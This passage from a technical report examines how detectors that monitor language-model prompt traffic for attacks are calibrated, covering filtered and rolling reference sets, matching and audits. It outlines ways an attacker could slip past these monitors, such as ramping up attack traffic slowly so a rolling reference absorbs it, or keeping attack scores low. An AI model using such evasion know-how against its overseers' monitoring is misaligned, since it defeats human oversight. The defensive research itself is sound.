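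They also reset the threshold so that only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded it, which amounts to testing with a tolerance. PCD still detected 99.57% of the attack batches and VD 99.93%. This is encouraging, but every attack batch consisted entirely of altered images. If only 5% of the images in a batch were altered, the difference in spread could easily be smaller than the difference between the two collections. The new threshold also accounts only for the benign shift used to set it.

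For a language model's hidden states, the closest result is a theoretical one about single texts. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, built a detector of machine-written text that sets its threshold $\tau$ on $n$ human-written examples. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between the hidden states of those examples and of the human-written texts met in use, that is, the average distance one would have to move the first set of states to turn it into the second. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples, the false-alarm rate in use is at most

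$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac1n+\min_{t>0}\left[\Pr(\tau-t\le S\le\tau)+\frac{2\kappa W}{t}\right],$$

where $S$ is the score of a human-written text from the calibration population and $\kappa$ sets the scale of the scores. The first term in the bracket is the share of such texts that score just below the threshold, which a small shift could push over it. The second limits the share that shifts by more than that. A similar bracket appears in the bound on missed detections, with the machine-written texts that score just above the threshold.

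More calibration data shrinks only the second and third terms of the bound. They add up to 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples and $\delta=5\%$, and to 0.4 points with 100,000 examples. The bracket stays the same if the extra examples come from the same wrong population. If scores are spread evenly just below the threshold, the bracket is proportional to $\sqrt W$, so the company has to cut the mismatch to a quarter of its size to halve the bracket. These are upper bounds, and the actual error rates may be much lower.

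*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a detector's error rates can change when prompts are much longer than those used to set its alarm threshold. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike two-sample tests, these probes learn from labelled attacks. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones, made by surrounding a request with whole collections of computer code. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens had a false-alarm rate of 1.88% on short harmless prompts and 43.97% on long ones. Another, which took a weighted average over the tokens, raised no false alarms on the long prompts, but the share of attacks it missed rose from 9.98% to 87.88%.

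The causes of both failures also apply to pooled hidden states in a two-sample test. The largest of 100 independent standard normal values averages 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 averages 3.9, so max pooling gives higher values for longer prompts. Mean pooling gives less variable values for longer prompts, because the random variation in an average shrinks as the number of tokens grows. A batch of long prompts may therefore have a different spread from a reference set of short prompts on the same subjects, and VD would respond to that difference.

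Kramár and colleagues largely solved the problem by adding long prompts to the training data of an attention-based probe. The probe missed 1.34% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts, but training it took 22 times the resources. A two-sample test can correct the mismatch with fewer resources, because adding long prompts to its reference set requires storing their pooled hidden states and recalibrating, and the simpler tests need no retraining.

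Text classifiers that look for prompt injections have similar trouble with topics. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 on a combined measure of precision and recall when the held-out data resembled its training data. But it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related subjects that they had drawn from public collections. Training on harmless prompts written to resemble injections nearly eliminated false alarms on other prompts written to the same guidelines, but most of the false alarms on the prompts from public collections remained. On legal text, another detector flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts.

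Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke errors, so the percentages don't estimate false-alarm rates in ordinary use, but they suggest that harmless examples written by a company's security staff are a poor substitute for what its customers write. A two-sample test may be even more sensitive to this substitution because it can respond to any difference in style, even one that makes the live prompts look less like attacks.

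### Filtered and raw traffic

A company that uses its own logs can avoid much of this mismatch, but it then has to deal with the attacks in them. Deleting the most suspicious prompts also removes unusual harmless ones, which continue to arrive in live traffic.

Suppose the deleted prompts are the highest-scoring share $c$ of ordinary traffic and none of them was an attack. A test of single inputs calibrated on the rest has a true false-alarm rate of

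$$c+(1-c)\,\alpha .$$

Deleting 2% of the reference inputs raises a 5% rate to 6.9% and a 1% rate to 3.0%. At a limit of one in 720, the true rate is about 2.1%, or 15 times what the company intended. The filter matters more at stricter limits because they depend on the inputs it removes.

A batch test can do even worse. After the same deletion, a clean batch of 300 prompts contains on average six of kinds that no longer occur in the reference set. If the company tests for inputs in the region the deletion left empty, a single one is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. Since 99.8% of clean batches contain at least one, a test aimed at rare attacks would raise a false alarm almost every time.

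Bashari and colleagues compared five ways of treating a contaminated reference set, and the table below shows four of them. The ordinary inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the outliers came from six other image collections, such as handwritten digits and textures. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate at a 1% limit, followed by the power relative to using the reference set untreated.

| Treatment of the reference set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
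|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | 0.8% / 1.00 | 0.5% / 1.00 | 0.4% / 1.00 |
| All outliers removed (impossible in practice) | 1.0% / 1.17 | 1.0% / 1.55 | 0.9% / 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed without checking | 1.7% / 1.66 | 2.7% / 2.79 | 3.6% / 4.16 |
| Highest 50 scores checked, only outliers removed | 1.0% / 1.17 | 1.0% / 1.52 | 0.8% / 1.79 |

At 5% contamination, a clean reference set would nearly double the test's power. Removing the highest-scoring inputs without checking them appears to quadruple it, but that comparison is unfair because the false-alarm rate is more than three times the limit. The unchecked removal took out exactly as many inputs as there were outliers, but it still produced too many false alarms because the score did not separate outliers from ordinary images well enough.

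The last row is Label-Trim, the method that Bashari and colleagues recommend. A person checks only the $k$ inputs with the highest scores, removes the outliers, and keeps those that are unusual but ordinary. The false-alarm rate is then at most about $\alpha + 1/(n_0+1)$, if the remaining outliers tend to score high and $k$ is at most $\alpha(n+1)$. A company with 10,000 reference prompts could check up to 100 of them at a 1% limit, but only 13 at a limit of one in 720. In an experiment on tabular data, false alarms also stayed within the limit for larger values of $k$. The outliers in these experiments were not designed to avoid detection, and an attacker who keeps the scores of attack prompts low would escape the check.

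Another solution for batch tests is to run the same automatic filter on live traffic. The company sends the prompts it flags to a separate review and compares the remaining live prompts with the remaining stored ones. If the filter applies a fixed rule to each prompt separately, it changes both clean distributions in the same way, so clean live and stored prompts are still exchangeable if they were before. The two-sample test can then detect only attacks that get past the filter. This does not work if people have cleaned the reference set by hand, because nobody checks live prompts in the same way.

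### Fixed and rolling references

A fixed reference set goes out of date. If a harmless trend moves the mean of a coordinate by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the shift reaches 0.2 standard deviations after 20 weeks, a shift that caused an alarm on nearly every clean batch in the earlier example. A rolling reference set of recent traffic, such as the last 30 days, removes most of this problem, but it also comes to include traffic from any attack that continues long enough.

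Suppose an attacker starts sending 5% of all prompts and continues at that rate. After 15 days, half of the 30-day reference period contains the attack, and the difference in attack share between current traffic and the reference set has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. After 30 days it is zero. If the attacker then stops, clean traffic differs from the reference set by 5%, and the MMD test may flag it.

An attacker who increases the attack traffic slowly can avoid even the initial difference. If the attack fraction rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the average over the previous 30 days stays about 1.55 points behind the current level. On day 100, attacks make up 10% of the traffic, but the test still measures a difference of only 1.55 points, the same as on day 40. By the quadratic rule, detecting the attack then takes about 42 times as much data as it would with a clean reference set.

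Leaving a gap between the reference period and the present makes slow growth easier to detect. If the 30-day period ends 60 days before the test, the difference on day 100 is about 7.6 points, but the reference data is up to three months old, so harmless trends have had more time to accumulate. A company could use a rolling reference for hourly tests and a fixed one for a monthly comparison, dividing the false-alarm limit between them. An alarm from only the monthly comparison would suggest a gradual change, whose cause an investigator would have to find.

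It may seem safe to refresh the reference data only with batches that raised no alarm. This doesn't keep out the slow attack, which never raises one. It also removes the clean batches that happened to look most unusual, and the damage builds up in clean-versus-clean calibration. Suppose each refresh replaces all calibration batches and discards those above the current 5% threshold. The true false-alarm rate is 9.75% after the first refresh and 14.3% after the second, and after $k$ refreshes it is

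$$1-0.95^{\,k+1},$$

or 43% after ten. To prevent this, investigators should examine the batches that raised alarms and return those they find clean. Even if they have time for only a random sample of these batches, the company can give the clean ones in that sample extra weight to stand in for the rest.

### Broad and matched references

A broad reference set covers every kind of prompt the company receives, but the proportions will differ from those on any given day. The company can match them by selecting stored prompts with the same mix of languages, topics and lengths as the batch. If 500 of 10,000 stored prompts are long and half of today's batch is long, the largest matched set has 500 long prompts and 500 short ones. With a batch of 300, matching reduces the effective sample size from 291 to 231. This modest loss is worthwhile because matching removes a harmless difference that could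 otherwise dominate the result. The company also needs only one test, rather than one for each topic. The test's permutations should exchange only prompts of the same type, since prompts of different types are not interchangeable.

Matching is easy for properties that the company can measure reliably, such as length and language. It becomes risky when an attack changes the property used for matching. If attackers send unusually long prompts, the company will compare them with equally long stored prompts, and the test will miss the rise in long prompts. It can still detect the attack if the attackers' prompts differ from ordinary long ones in other ways. The company would also see the rise if it separately monitored the mix of prompts, for instance the daily share above a certain length.

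Matching also fails when the reference set contains no comparable prompts. For example, a company that gains its first Japanese customers may have no stored prompts in Japanese to compare theirs with. Min and colleagues' single-prompt detector had the same problem with emails and code. Until the company has collected enough clean Japanese prompts, it is better to leave this traffic out of the test and monitor it by other means than to let it cause an alarm in every batch.

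### Checking that a sample is attack-free

No statistical test on the reference set alone can establish that it is free of attacks. If the company splits the set at random and compares the halves, any attacks appear in both at about the same rate, so their effect cancels out. Comparing one month with another reveals attacks that came and went but not those that continued throughout.

A random audit gives more direct evidence. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the stored prompts are attacks, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen prompts include none is about $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. So if an audit of 3,000 prompts finds no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of the stored prompts. Proving that there are none would require checking every prompt.

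A small contamination rate is usually harmless for a test based on averages. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the attack fraction that the company wants to detect, the test needs about 1.23 times as much data ($1/0.9^2$). A company concerned about 5% attacks can therefore tolerate 0.5% contamination, for which an audit of about 600 prompts is enough. For 1% attacks, the audit needs to cover about 3,000 prompts. Tests that look for attacks in empty regions need a cleaner reference set, as the earlier example with 50 stored attacks shows.

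The company could also discard the unaudited prompts and use only the 3,000 audited ones as the reference set. With batches of 300, this reduces the effective sample size by about 6%, from 291 with all 10,000 prompts to 273. For small batches, auditing 3,000 prompts may therefore be more useful than storing more unaudited ones, although the smaller set makes the false-alarm rate vary more from company to company. The audited set must still be fairly large. When Bashari and colleagues used only what remained of 50 checked images, the test had no power at a 1% limit because the smallest possible p-value was about 2%.

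An audited sample can also be used to test the unaudited remainder. Zhou and colleagues suggest batch tests for cleaning training data, and the same approach would apply here. With 3,000 audited and 7,000 unaudited prompts, the effective sample size is 2,100, and under the assumptions of the earlier illustration, the bound guarantees detection only if at least 10% of the unaudited prompts are attacks. The test could therefore find a heavily contaminated source, but a pass would not show that the contamination rate is below 1%.

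All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only half, the audit of 3,000 prompts supports a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Queries used for model extraction can be ordinary questions, so reviewers may recognise almost none of them, and the audit provides practically no evidence about these attacks. The company then has to rely on where the prompts came from. It could use traffic from customers whose identity and purpose it has verified, or group stored prompts by account and look for accounts that work through a subject systematically. For a newly discovered attack method, it could use prompts from before the method was known, though attackers may have used it earlier. Each of these choices makes the sample more likely to be clean but less like the company's current traffic. The company should therefore compare the sample with recent traffic and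 investigate the differences before using it as a reference.
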